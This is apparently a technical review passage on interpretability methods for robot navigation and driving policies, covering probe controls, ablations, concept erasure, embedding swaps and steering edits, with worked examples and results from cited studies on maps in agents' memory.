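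A probe that is a small neural network can test for a nonlinear code. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which nonlinear probes recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones. But in *Refit the Probe*, a nonlinear probe did no better where the linear one had done poorly (in one case it scored 52.5%, compared with 56.0% for the linear probe), which makes a hidden nonlinear code less likely. If a nonlinear probe does succeed, the original objection applies again, because an unrestricted probe may succeed through its own power, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). This is when to use random labels and an untrained network as controls.

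A probe can also miss information in an embedding because of how the labels are defined. Garg re-examined a network trained on the moves of Othello, a board game in which discs change colour during play. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached 74%, less than the 80% that Garg obtained from a record of who had placed each disc, ignoring later colour changes. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe reached 99%. Similarly, a probe of a robot's embedding might recover the distance to the left wall well but the distance to the north wall hardly at all, because the camera turns with the robot.

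Too few examples are the easiest explanation to overlook. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculated how much data a failed probe needs before its failure means anything. They assume that only a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs show the property, and that in these inputs the two classes form clusters $s$ standard deviations apart. With $n$ independent examples, the smallest fraction that a test can reliably detect is about

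$$\alpha^* = \frac{2.05\,(z_1 + z_2)}{s\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses. For 5% false alarms and 20% misses, they add up to 2.49.

Suppose the label indicates whether the nearest chair is to the left or right, the chair is visible in only some frames, and $s$ is 1. For the probe to succeed, the chair would need to be visible in 51% of the frames with 100 independent frames, or 10% with 2,500. If the chair appears in 5% of the frames, a failure with 2,500 frames is inconclusive, and Hai and Li recommend reporting it as "underpowered".

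Without such a formula, the engineer can train the probe on 5, 10, 20 and 40 buildings and plot the test score. If the score is still rising at 40, the probe needs more data. The engineer can also use the same number of examples to probe for something that the embedding almost certainly contains, such as overall brightness. If that probe fails too, the problem is in the procedure.

These checks would help explain why, in LCLA, linear probes found obstacle distance in the expert's layer but not in the adapter's copy, a question the paper left open. The probes' success on the expert's layer makes a shortage of data or a bad label less likely. The next steps would be to train a small network probe on the copy and to probe the features the adapter receives from the vision-language model. If a probe can read the distance from those features but no probe finds it in the copy, the adapter probably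 dropped it.

### New buildings, cameras and viewpoints

A probe can pass all of these controls and still fail when the camera height changes. Suppose the camera is 0.3 m above the floor and the probe estimates the distance to a wall from where the wall meets the floor in the image. If that edge appears at an angle $\theta$ below the horizon, the distance is $0.3 / \tan\theta$ metres, so an angle of 16.7 degrees means 1 m. On a robot with the camera at 0.15 m, the same angle means 0.5 m, but the probe still outputs 1 m. The probe would score well in every building as long as the camera stayed at its original height.

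Ding's experiment offers a way to test for such shortcuts. Each scene contained two objects, and the renderer kept their centres at the same two pixels while the camera moved, so a probe couldn't read the viewing direction from where the objects appeared. Ding then sorted the test images by how far the camera was from the nearest training position. Images counted as covered if that distance was less than a quarter of the distance between the objects, and as uncovered if it was at least half.

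The probes on both vision models that Ding examined in detail failed in uncovered positions when the scene contained cylinders instead of spheres. Ding attributes this to the cylinder's visible top, whose appearance depends on the camera's height as well as its direction. A test with only one kind of obstacle could therefore give a misleadingly good result.

For a robot, the engineer can record the camera's height, its angle to the wall and its distance from the wall for every training frame, then report the score separately for test frames close to some training frame and test frames far from all of them. The engineer should also test a probe on a few simple measurements, such as the position of the floor edge and the average brightness. If both probes are equally accurate in familiar positions but only the embedding's probe remains accurate elsewhere, the embedding offers more than those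 measurements. To see what the embedding's probe depends on, the engineer can render the same positions again, changing only the lighting, then only the floor, then only the camera's height.

If the probe fails in a new building, the engineer can train a new one on some drives from that building and test it on the others. If the new probe works, the embedding still encodes the quantity, but in a different form, and a controller trained in the old buildings may misread it as the old probe did. Ding found something similar with scanned household objects. No single set of directions in the vision model's internal numbers worked for all pairs of objects, but a probe trained on one pair could read the viewing direction to within a few degrees near its training positions.

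If the new probe fails as well, the images themselves may be less informative. Garg trained a network to estimate an overall effect from several noisy studies, then tested it on noisier ones. The R² of a probe for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe therefore recovered about as much of the available range as before (82% compared with 78%), so the lower R² didn't mean that the network had stopped working properly. For a robot in a dark building, the equivalent check is to train a large network to find the walls directly from the new images. If that network also struggles, the robot needs a better camera or a lamp, and retraining the vision network won't help much.

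## Testing whether the controller uses the quantity

A controller can ignore a quantity that a probe decodes perfectly. In the corridor example, where $z_1 = (l + r)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = (l - r)/\sqrt{2}$, the controller turns left at a rate of $0.71\,z_2$. A probe can recover the corridor's width exactly from $z_1$, but the turn rate doesn't depend on $z_1$. An engineer could fix $z_1$ at any value without changing how the robot steers.

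To test for use, the engineer changes the quantity inside the embedding, leaves the rest alone, and records what the controller does. These are the results for a robot with the left wall at 1 m and the right wall at 3 m:

| Change to the embedding | $(z_1, z_2)$ | Clearances it now represents | Turning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.83, −1.41) | 1 m and 3 m | −1 |
| $z_1$ raised to 4.24 | (4.24, −1.41) | 2 m and 4 m | −1 |
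| Left clearance raised to 2 m | (3.54, −0.71) | 2 m and 3 m | −0.5 |
| Left clearance set to zero | (2.12, −2.12) | 0 m and 3 m | −1.5 |

Raising the left clearance from 1 m to 2 m moves $z_2$ from −1.41 to −0.71 and halves the turn, so the controller uses the left clearance to steer. It doesn't use the width to steer, but it might use the width for something else, such as slowing down in narrow corridors, so the engineer should record every output of the controller.

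### What to put in place of the removed value

During an ablation, the controller still needs a full list of numbers, so the engineer has to put some value $c$ in place of the old one. For a direction $v$ of length one, the altered embedding is

$$z' = z + (c - v^\top z)\,v ,$$

which sets the value along $v$ to $c$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. For the left clearance, $v$ is (0.71, 0.71) and $v^\top z$ is the clearance in metres.

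In the corridor, setting $c$ to zero means that the robot is touching the left wall, so the controller turns right harder, at a rate of −1.5. If the average left clearance is 2 m, setting $c$ to 2 instead gives a $z_2$ of −0.71 and a rate of −0.5, which is how the controller steers with the left wall at a typical distance. The first ablation strengthens the turn and the second weakens it, although both are meant to remove the same quantity from the same frame.

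*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a language model's components too. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both kinds of ablation while cutting a language model down to the parts needed for one task. Zero ablation required keeping more parts to maintain performance.

The average can also be a value that never occurs. If the left wall is always either 0.5 m or 3.5 m away, the controller has never received an embedding for 2 m. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the value from a randomly chosen frame. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the value with whichever constant reduces performance least. If even that constant makes the robot collide more, the controller needs the quantity to vary from frame to frame.

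The engineer has to average the absolute size of the effect over many frames, so that opposite changes don't cancel out. Suppose the left clearance is uniformly distributed between 0.5 m and 3.5 m, and the engineer fixes it at 2 m. The turning rate then changes by $0.5\,(2 - l)$, which is positive near the wall and negative far from it. The average change is zero, but the average absolute change is 0.375.

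A change in one command may also be a poor predictor of whether the robot still arrives. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) blurred the stored past images of four navigation models that follow written instructions. One model, AwareVLN, changed its individual actions relatively little, but its success rate fell from 58% to 16% when 90% of the stored images were blurred. Another, CorrectNav, changed its actions substantially, but its success rate fell only from 56% to 36%. It therefore makes sense to measure both the command in fixed frames and the collisions in complete runs.

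### Fixing single units: iSEE

The simplest ablation fixes individual numbers at their averages. Dwivedi and colleagues did this in 2022 with iSEE, an early system for interpreting navigation networks. They trained controllers in simulated rooms for two tasks. In ObjectNav, the robot must find a kind of object, such as a bowl. In PointNav, it must reach a given position, and a simulated sensor reports the distance and direction to that position at every step.

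For each task, they used two vision networks. One was a ResNet18 already trained on ordinary photographs and kept frozen, and the other was a small five-layer network trained together with the controller. A recurrent network combined each embedding with the goal. All the probes and ablations were applied to the recurrent network's memory state of 512 numbers, or units, so the results concern the robot's history as well as the current image.

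All eight networks, four trained and four untrained, had to follow the same human-driven routes, which included deliberate collisions, so that their scores could be compared. The untrained ResNet versions were untrained only in the recurrent network and the parts after it, because the ResNet kept the weights it had learned from photographs.

Boosted trees predicted each quantity from the memory state. In ObjectNav, the trained ResNet version encoded reachability much better than the other three networks. The AUC of 0.75 mentioned earlier was its score for the point two grid steps ahead, and scores fell towards the points behind the robot. It also did best on the target's visibility and on whether the robot had already visited a place.

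In PointNav, even the untrained networks predicted reachability. Dwivedi and colleagues suspected that the position sensor was the reason, so they replaced its readings with noise. Reachability then became easier to predict for points in the camera's view than for points outside it, but training still gave the ResNet version no advantage. When they blanked the images and kept the sensor, reachability became easier to predict for points behind the robot than for the others. This is probably because a change in the distance to the target shows that the robot has just moved, so the place behind it must be free.

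To choose which units to remove, the researchers used SHAP, which divides a probe's prediction among its inputs. Imagine revealing the units to the probe one at a time. The contribution of unit $i$ is the change in the prediction when its value appears, averaged over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[\, f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R) \right] .$$

Here $M$ is the number of units, $R$ is an order, $P_i^R$ is the set of units revealed before $i$, and $f$ is the expected prediction given the revealed units. For example, unit 402 of the ObjectNav network had high values when something blocked the way ahead. But SHAP describes the probe, so the ablations were needed to test whether the controller uses the same units.

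In ObjectNav, holding constant just the 10 units most relevant to the target's visibility made the robot's routes much less efficient, and had a larger effect than holding 50 random units constant. Holding the reachability units constant reduced efficiency by less, and the success rate rose. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the robot may have explored more. In PointNav, holding 50 reachability units constant had almost no effect.

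The ablation doesn't establish that the PointNav controller ignores obstacles. Suppose a controller brakes if either of two units signals an obstacle. Holding one unit constant changes nothing because the other still triggers braking, so an engineer who tests them separately could wrongly conclude that the controller uses neither. Dwivedi and colleagues held up to 50 units constant at once, but the remaining 462 might still have encoded reachability, and they did not train a new probe to check.

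Their PointNav results also show the opposite error. Fixing the 50 units most relevant to the distance from the starting point cut success almost to zero. This isn't strong evidence that the controller tracks how far it has come, because six of those units were also among the 50 most relevant to the distance to the target, and fixing only those six caused a drastic drop. The most relevant unit for the distance from the start was also practically constant.

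The researchers also fixed units that were irrelevant to every quantity the networks had learned. Fixing half of these reduced PointNav success from 88% to 58%, so the list of quantities was missing something the controller needed.

### Erasing a direction

When a quantity is spread over many coordinates, the engineer has to remove directions instead of single units. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection. The engineer trains a linear classifier to predict, say, whether the way ahead is blocked. Projecting every embedding at right angles to the classifier's direction $w$ then removes whatever that classifier used:

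$$z' = z - \frac{w^\top z}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w .$$

The engineer trains a new classifier on the altered embeddings, removes its direction too, and repeats the process. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) stops when new classifiers do no better than always guessing the more common answer. The controller then drives using embeddings with all these directions removed. Because each projection sets the embedding's component along a direction to zero, it helps to subtract the average embedding first and add it back afterwards. Otherwise the altered embedding can indicate that the robot is touching the wall.

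*LEACE* (2023) presents least-squares concept erasure, a one-step method. It relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average embedding is the same for every class, which is equivalent to every coordinate having zero covariance with the labels. The method meets this condition with the smallest possible average squared change to the embeddings.

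It first subtracts the average embedding and rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. It then finds the part that correlates with the labels, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts that part from the original embedding. For a single distance $y$, the result simplifies to

$$z' = z - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, \hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}\,(\hat y - \bar y) ,$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction of an ordinary least-squares probe and $\bar y$ is the average distance. Each coordinate loses whatever the probe's prediction explains about it, and the average embedding stays the same.

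This also removes part of any other quantity that is correlated with the distance. Suppose both clearances average 2 m and vary equally, and the engineer uses LEACE to erase the left clearance when the walls are at 1 m and 3 m:

| Correlation between clearances | Left after erasure | Right after erasure | Turning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 m | 3 m | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 2 m | 2.5 m | −0.25 |
| −1 (every corridor 4 m wide) | 2 m | 2 m | 0 |

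The controller is the same in all three rows and gives both walls equal weight. In the last row, erasing the left clearance stops the robot from turning, but only because it also erased the right clearance. To separate the two clearances, the engineer needs corridors of different widths, or a simulator in which one wall can move alone.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear prediction. Suppose an embedding is 0 when the way is free and 1 or −1, equally often, when it is blocked. The average is zero in both cases, so LEACE would leave the embedding unchanged, although a small network could distinguish blocked from free perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even when the averages are equal, a linear score can rank blocked frames above free ones more often than chance, so a probe's AUC may stay above 0.5 after a successful erasure. For a yes/no quantity, LEACE also removes at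 most one direction, and a controller with several layers could still use what remains.

### Refitting the probe after an ablation

*Refit the Probe* shows that removing the one direction a probe reads doesn't test whether the controller needs the information, though many researchers treat the resulting change in performance as the answer. Suppose an embedding contains the same yes/no answer twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe happens to read the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one reads the second copy perfectly. The controller's performance collapses if it used the first copy and stays the same if it used the second, but the information remains in the embedding either way.

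The paper tested this on small networks of five designs, each trained to track a property of a sequence while reading it. In one task the property was whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, in another the combined effect of a series of permutations, and in a third how deeply brackets were nested. A probe retrained after the ablation recovered its original accuracy in every case checked. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced a network's accuracy by close to a third, but the retrained probe was as accurate as before.

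On the other two tasks, the networks depended on the information, but removing one direction didn't reveal this. It lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would usually count as evidence that the networks didn't use the information. The paper then used iterative nullspace projection to remove up to 100 of the 128 directions. In nine of the ten combinations of task and design, performance fell by 78% to 98% of its margin above chance. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

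The random comparison is essential because removing many directions does damage regardless of what they contain. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions reduced one network's margin by 59%, so the paper compared the results at 32 directions instead. Removing 32 of the probe's directions reduced the margin by 83%, while removing 32 random ones reduced it by 4%. Far fewer directions can be removed from a navigation embedding of 32 numbers, since removing 10 would delete nearly a third of what the controller receives from the image.

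Refitting the probe also shows whether the quantity can still be recovered from correlated ones. Suppose an engineer finds the direction for left clearance in varied corridors, then fixes the embedding's value along it to represent 2 m in a building where every corridor is 4 m wide. The robot still turns, but at half its usual rate. A new probe trained in that building recovers the left clearance perfectly by subtracting the right clearance from 4 m. The remaining turn therefore doesn't show whether the controller could steer without information about the left wall's position.

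The embedding can also vary so little along a direction that removing that direction does nothing. After training a probe on rescaled coordinates, the engineer has to divide its weights by the coordinates' spreads to apply them to the original embedding. This multiplies the weight on a coordinate with a spread of 0.01 by 100, even though that coordinate barely varies. *Refit the Probe* compares the variation along the probe's direction with the variation along random directions, and disregards single-direction results if the first is less than three times the second.

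If a new probe fails after the erasure and the robot drives as before, the engineer has good evidence that the controller does not need the quantity in a linearly decodable form. In one run of the parity task, removing 23 directions left a new probe with 51.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and the network still solved the task. The quantity may have survived in a nonlinear form. If the new probe succeeds, the engineer has to remove more directions before drawing any conclusion.

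### Swapping part of the embedding between two scenes

Erasure shows whether the controller can manage without a quantity. A swap shows whether the controller acts on a different value when it receives one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure for language models, and it carries over directly to a robot:

1. Run the vision network on scene A and save its embedding $z_A$.
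2. Run it on scene B, and replace the value along $v$ with the value from scene A:
$$z_B' = z_B + (v^\top z_A - v^\top z_B)\,v .$$
3. Pass $z_B'$ to the controller and record the command.

The scenes should differ only in the quantity of interest. For example, the left wall could be at 2 m in scene A and 1 m in scene B, with the right wall at 3 m in both. The controller's turn rate is −0.5 in A and −1 in B. Replacing the left clearance in B's embedding with A's value changes the turn rate to −0.5, which accounts for the whole difference. Replacing only $z_1$ leaves it at −1. Replacing the entire embedding reproduces scene A's command if the goal and the robot's own state are also the same, so this is a useful check that the software works. Researchers can transplant a recurrent controller's memory state in the same way.

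Swapping and erasing can give different results. In one pretrained network in *Refit the Probe*, replacing a layer's whole output restored 97.5% of the difference between two inputs on the parity task, but removing the probe's single direction at that layer had almost no effect.

A successful swap can still be misleading because, as Makelov and colleagues show, it can change behaviour through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose one coordinate holds the left clearance but the controller ignores it, and another is zero in every real image but would add to the turning rate if it changed. If the left wall is 3 m away in scene A and 1 m away in scene B, these coordinates are (3, 0) and (1, 0). Replacing scene B's component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with scene A's gives (2, 1). The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the robot turns further left, which wrongly suggests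 that the controller uses the left clearance.

This is most likely when software searches for any direction that produces the desired behaviour, because the search will find a diagonal like this one. To check, the engineer can split the direction into a part that changes the controller's output and a part that doesn't, then test whether the first part varies with the quantity in real images. In the example, the first part doesn't vary at all. Makelov and colleagues found bottleneck layers less prone to the problem than the wide layers inside a network's blocks, which is encouraging for navigation embeddings.

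Swaps can also create embeddings that no image would produce. Suppose each clearance lies between 0.5 m and 3.5 m. Taking $z_1$ from a scene with both walls at 0.5 m, and $z_2$ from one with the left wall at 0.5 m and the right wall at 3.5 m, gives (0.71, −2.12). This represents a right clearance of 2 m and a left clearance of −1 m, which would put the robot inside the left wall. The controller's response to such an embedding is little evidence of how it normally drives.

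Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce such impossible combinations unless the real embeddings fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. They also found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders, produced altered embeddings outside the usual range. The unusual part of an embedding is harmless if the controller ignores it, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway that real images never activate, especially if the robot then happens to do what the engineer expected.

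A simple safeguard is to measure how far each altered embedding lies from its nearest real one, and compare that distance with the usual one between real embeddings from different drives. In a simulator, the engineer can do better by moving the wall, rendering the new image, and checking whether the controller responds as it did to the swap.

### Editing along a direction

The engineer adds a multiple of a direction to the embedding, $z' = z + \alpha v$, and records the controller's command for several positive and negative values of $\alpha$. If the controller uses the left clearance, increasing the clearance encoded in the embedding should make the robot turn further left, with the command changing gradually. The engineer should repeat the test with random directions of the same length.

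The direction a probe uses to read a quantity may differ from the direction that changes only that quantity. The earlier network outputs $z_1 = l$ and $z_2 = l + r$, so walls at 1 m on the left and 3 m on the right give the embedding (1, 4). A perfect probe for the right clearance computes $z_2 - z_1$. To raise its output from 3 m to 4 m along the probe's own direction, the engineer adds (−0.5, 0.5) and gets (0.5, 4.5), which also reduces the left clearance to 0.5 m. Adding (0, 1) instead would raise the right clearance to 4 m and keep the left clearance at 1 m.

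The average difference between embeddings of scenes that differ only in the quantity is a safer direction to use. If the engineer renders 200 places twice, with the right wall moved by 10 cm in the second image, the average difference is the direction in which moving the wall shifts the embedding.

Being able to read a quantity from a policy's internal numbers doesn't mean that editing those numbers will change it as intended. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that moves a robot arm to put two mugs on plates. Linear probes predicted the mugs' current positions from the policy's internal numbers with an R² of 0.58 to 0.97. The researchers then shifted those numbers along the probes' directions and ran the resulting movements in a simulator. For four of seven quantities, the typical change was in the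 wrong direction. For example, an edit meant to raise the gripper lowered it by 4.2 mm, and one meant to bring a mug closer to its plate moved it 11.3 mm farther away.

They got much better results from a direction that takes the controller into account. They trained a probe to predict how a planned movement would change the quantity, then calculated which change to the internal numbers would alter the planned movement so that the quantity increased most. Edits in this direction raised the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 test states, and raised the gripper by 9.8 mm. This is useful for steering a robot, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem that the controller uses the quantity. The method chooses the direction by its effect on the controller's output, so it would find some way to raise the gripper even if the controller never used the gripper's height.

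*RoboIRS* (2026) edits robot policies along directions that separate successful from failed runs. It tests whether to add or subtract the direction, rather than assuming that moving towards the successful runs will help.

Makowski and colleagues made edits of this kind in navigation models. In their first test, they fixed the values of units associated with words such as "forward" and "left" in DualVLN, which is built on a vision-language model and uses a separate network to produce its movements. Favouring "left" over "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. Favouring "forward" over turning reduced left turns by 19.3% but right turns by only 0.8%. The effects were in the expected direction, but the test covered only five episodes.

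The second test concerned AwareVLN, which sometimes writes out its reasoning before it acts. It did so in 12% of decisions with its usual camera, but in only 3% after the researchers switched to a lower, wide-angle one. They subtracted the average internal numbers before direct actions from the average before written reasoning, and added the difference at one layer:

| Strength of the edit | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
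|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions with reasoning, average difference added | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of decisions with reasoning, random direction added | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The steady increase and the flat random comparison are good evidence that this direction controls whether the model writes out its reasoning.

The test on a real robot is harder to interpret. In more than 40 trials, the unedited model reached its goal 37.2% of the time. When an operator saw it fail, the researchers applied the edit and let it continue, which raised the total success rate to 74.4%. But this gave the robot a second chance as well as an edit. Without a comparison in which it continued unedited or with an edit that used a random direction, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the edit.

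### Combining probes with edits in driving policies

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes, scene changes, and edits on the same policies. They studied one policy that copies recorded driving, one trained by reward, and SMART, a network that predicts the movements of several vehicles. All three receive the positions of the car and surrounding vehicles instead of camera images, so the study leaves out the vision network, but its methods would work on an embedding.

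Linear probes predicted which cell of an 8-by-8 grid each nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They did better on the policies' internal representations than on the raw inputs, so the policies had made other vehicles' movements easier to predict. With more training data, this advantage became concentrated on vehicles that would be close to the car. But the policies didn't clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

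The researchers then removed vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. When no other vehicles remained, both the copying policy and the reward-trained one drove off the road more often and made less progress, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. Both policies had apparently learned to rely on other traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it. This test needs no probe or access to the network's internals. A navigation engineer could run a similar test by removing furniture far from the robot's path.

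In the copying policy's collisions, the probe's signal for the space around the car became strong only in the last second, which is probably too late to avoid a crash. An average probe score would have hidden this delay. The reward-trained policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that the evidence is weak.

To test whether these predictions affect the car's plan, Jeon and colleagues edited the internal numbers for one nearby vehicle in an early layer. If $g$ is that vehicle's list of numbers and $w^s$ is the probe's direction for the chosen grid cell at future time $s$, the edited list is

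$$g' = g + \frac{\alpha}{\lvert S \rvert} \sum_{s \in S} w^s ,$$

where $S$ is the set of future times. They let the rest of the network run, and used a second probe in a later layer to read where the car itself planned to go. In some scenes, they moved the predicted vehicle into the car's path to see whether the plan would change to avoid it. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan improved.

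| Scenes in which the plan changed as intended | Copying policy | Reward-trained policy | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted vehicle moved to create or remove a conflict | 28 of 43 | 32 of 53 | 33 of 51 |
| Wrong prediction corrected | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |

The copying policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 scenes where it needed to, but planned to speed up in only 4 of the 15 where that was needed. It seems to use other vehicles' predicted positions much more to decide where to go than to decide when it can safely speed up.

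Jeon and colleagues also tried edits towards random grid cells, but report them only as examples. The plan stayed the same in some and became erratic in others. Without a count, we can't tell how often an arbitrary edit would have changed the plan too. The evidence is also limited because the second probe read the plan from internal numbers and the edited policies didn't drive. The controller may not use a plan that a probe can decode, so the edit also needs to change the steering and speed commands. On a navigation robot, the engineer can record those commands directly and then let the edited controller finish the run in simulation.

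## What probes have found in navigation systems

Most probing studies of navigation have examined the memory state, and far fewer the embedding of a single image. A finding that a robot "has a map" therefore usually describes information the robot gathered over a whole drive, often partly from sensors other than the camera.

### Maps and forecasts from a real robot's memory

Of these studies, Janny and colleagues' has the most evidence from a physical robot, with 262 episodes in a real building. Their robot must reach a position given relative to its starting point. Three times a second, it receives a colour image, distances from four depth sensors, two estimates of its own position and speed, and its previous action. A two-layer recurrent network combines these inputs into a memory state of 1,024 numbers per layer. A linear layer then picks one of 28 combinations of forward speed and turning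 rate.

Janny and colleagues trained the system with reinforcement learning in simulation. An extra training term pushed the memory state to encode the goal's current position relative to the robot, but no such term covered walls or free space. The simulator reproduced how the real robot accelerates and brakes, and the trained robot reached its goal in 92.5% of real runs. A version trained in simulation with instant speed changes reached the goal in only 10%.

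To look for a map, the researchers trained a decoder to predict from the memory state which parts of a 3 m by 3 m square around the robot were free. The training data came from simulated drives through other buildings. The decoded maps matched the test building's floor plan well, even around doors and glass walls, both in simulation and with memory states recorded on the real robot. But the errors were large in the dead zone, the area that the depth sensors can't measure.

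The decoded map has large errors in the dead zone, which a robot with a lasting map could fill in from what it measured a moment earlier. This suggests that the decoded map depends heavily on current measurements. Even the corners of the square are only 2.1 m from the robot, so the depth sensors can measure much of it directly. Janny and colleagues don't compare their decoder with one that receives only those measurements, or with one that receives an untrained network's memory state. Their result shows that the local layout can be recovered from a real robot's memory, but it doesn't show how much training contributed.

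The map also provides little evidence of what the vision network extracts from colour images. In a separate test, the researchers replaced one kind of input at a time with data from other scenes and measured the effect on navigation. The robot relied heavily on its wheel odometry and depth sensors, and much less on the colour camera.

Janny and colleagues also tested whether the memory state reveals where the robot is about to go. For each of the next 20 steps, they trained a separate linear probe to predict the robot's position and heading from the current memory state $h_t$:

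$$\hat p_{t+i} = W_i h_t + b_i .$$

In unfamiliar buildings, the predicted position about 6 seconds ahead was off by 0.77 m on average. A second version of the probe, which also received the goal and one action, was off by 0.44 m. According to the paper's formula, this action was the one taken just before the predicted moment, which is about 6 seconds in the future for the longest forecast. Part of the improvement therefore comes from information that the memory state didn't contain.

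An error of 0.77 m is fairly small for a robot that can drive at 1 m/s in simulation. However, the memory state receives the robot's speed directly, and the paper doesn't compare the forecasts with a prediction that the robot keeps its current speed and turning rate. In the trajectories the paper shows, the predicted turns line up with the real ones, which is better evidence of a short-term plan. Even then, the probe may be detecting the turn the robot is about to make and not the wall it is turning to avoid.

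To see what the memory is for, the researchers repeatedly reset it to zero while the real robot was driving. Each time, they also redefined the goal relative to the robot's current position, so that the reset resembled the start of a new episode.

| When the memory was wiped | Success on the real robot | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Only within 2 m of the goal (the default) | 100% | 63.3% |
| Every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% |
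| Every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% |
| Every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% |
| Never | 40% | 32.3% |

Path efficiency here is a standard score called SPL. A failed run scores zero, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the distance the robot drove.

Each setting had at most 20 runs, so the difference between wiping the memory every 30 seconds and every 3 seconds is only one or two runs. Still, a robot that never remembered more than 3 seconds reached its goal in three quarters of runs. Recent measurements were apparently enough to get past most walls. According to Janny and colleagues, the robot lost track of where it had already been and got stuck. In the last row, a robot that kept its memory to the end often stopped too early, so old memory can also do harm.

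Wiping the memory state removes everything in it at once, so it can't show that the decoded map guides the robot. Some of the robot's behaviour suggests it made poor use of the layout. Janny and colleagues describe "tunnel vision", in which the robot entered areas that a person could easily have recognised as dead ends. In one crowded episode, people blocked a doorway, and the system's estimate of its future reward fell as the robot searched for a way around. The estimate rose sharply when the robot turned back to try another door. The rise looks like a response to a changed plan, but the evidence is a single episode chosen after the fact.

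### Free space in earlier systems

Researchers were decoding free space from navigation networks well before this. Gupta, Tolani and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation*, built a system whose memory state is a grid seen from above, with the robot at the centre. When the robot moves, the software shifts and rotates the grid to match. The vision network turns each new image into an update $f'_t$ with a confidence $c'_t$ for each cell, and the software combines it with the shifted old values:

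$$f_t = \frac{f_{t-1}\,c_{t-1} + f'_t\,c'_t}{c_{t-1} + c'_t} .$$

If a cell has the value 0.2 with confidence 1, and the estimate from the new image is 0.8 with confidence 3, the updated value is 0.65. The designers fixed the position of each cell but not the meaning of its values. Training only required the planner to copy the shortest routes, so the values could represent anything that helped with this.

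Gupta and colleagues then trained simple readouts to predict free space from the grid. In the examples they show, the predictions match the corridors and room entrances that the robot had visited and extend through doorways into space it hadn't seen. Other readouts distinguish free space in hallways from free space in rooms. A system that only records measured surfaces could not predict unseen space or make this distinction.

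These results are presented as pictures, without scores or an untrained-network baseline. The spatial layout is also less surprising than it would be in an ordinary memory state, because the software moves the grid with the robot. It is more interesting that training filled the grid with information that can be used to predict free space. The grid also helped navigation. With colour images in an unfamiliar building, the system reached 80.0% of its goals, compared with 69.5% for one with an ordinary recurrent memory.

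*A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* (Singh, Salvador and colleagues, 2022) makes a more controlled comparison between two simulated robots trained to find household objects. Both used the same frozen vision network and a recurrent memory. One learned only from reward, while the other also learned from a scene graph, a list of the objects seen so far with their positions and relationships. The second robot was trained to make its memory state match the graph from the same moment better than it matched graphs from other moments in the training batch.

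The researchers drove both robots along the same routes and trained linear probes on the robots' memory states. The probes predicted whether the robot could occupy each of 36 places around it, in 12 directions and at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 m. The samples contained equal numbers of free and blocked places, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Scene-graph training improved the predictions in every direction, most of all behind the robot.

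The information about places behind the robot must come from earlier images. The vision network was frozen, so scene-graph training can't have changed any image's embedding. It could only have changed what the memory stored and how easily a linear probe could decode it. A probe on the single-image embedding would have given the same score for both robots.

All the probe data came from houses the robots had trained in, so the scores may not carry over to new houses. The comparison was with a robot trained on reward alone rather than an untrained network. The memory was also far from complete, since a probe for whether the robot had returned to an earlier position and heading was right 56.2% of the time with scene-graph training and 52.1% without it, barely better than guessing.

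### Maps in agents without a camera

The simulated agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* can't see. The researchers trained them with reinforcement learning in 483 scanned scenes. At each step, an agent receives the goal's position, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its previous action. It can learn about walls only by bumping into them, and it can store that information only in a memory state of 3,072 numbers.

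In unfamiliar buildings, these agents reached 95.1% of their goals, with a path efficiency of 62.9%. They spent most of their time close to walls, following them. With no memory of earlier steps, they almost never succeeded, and their performance improved as their memory was lengthened, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 m of travel.

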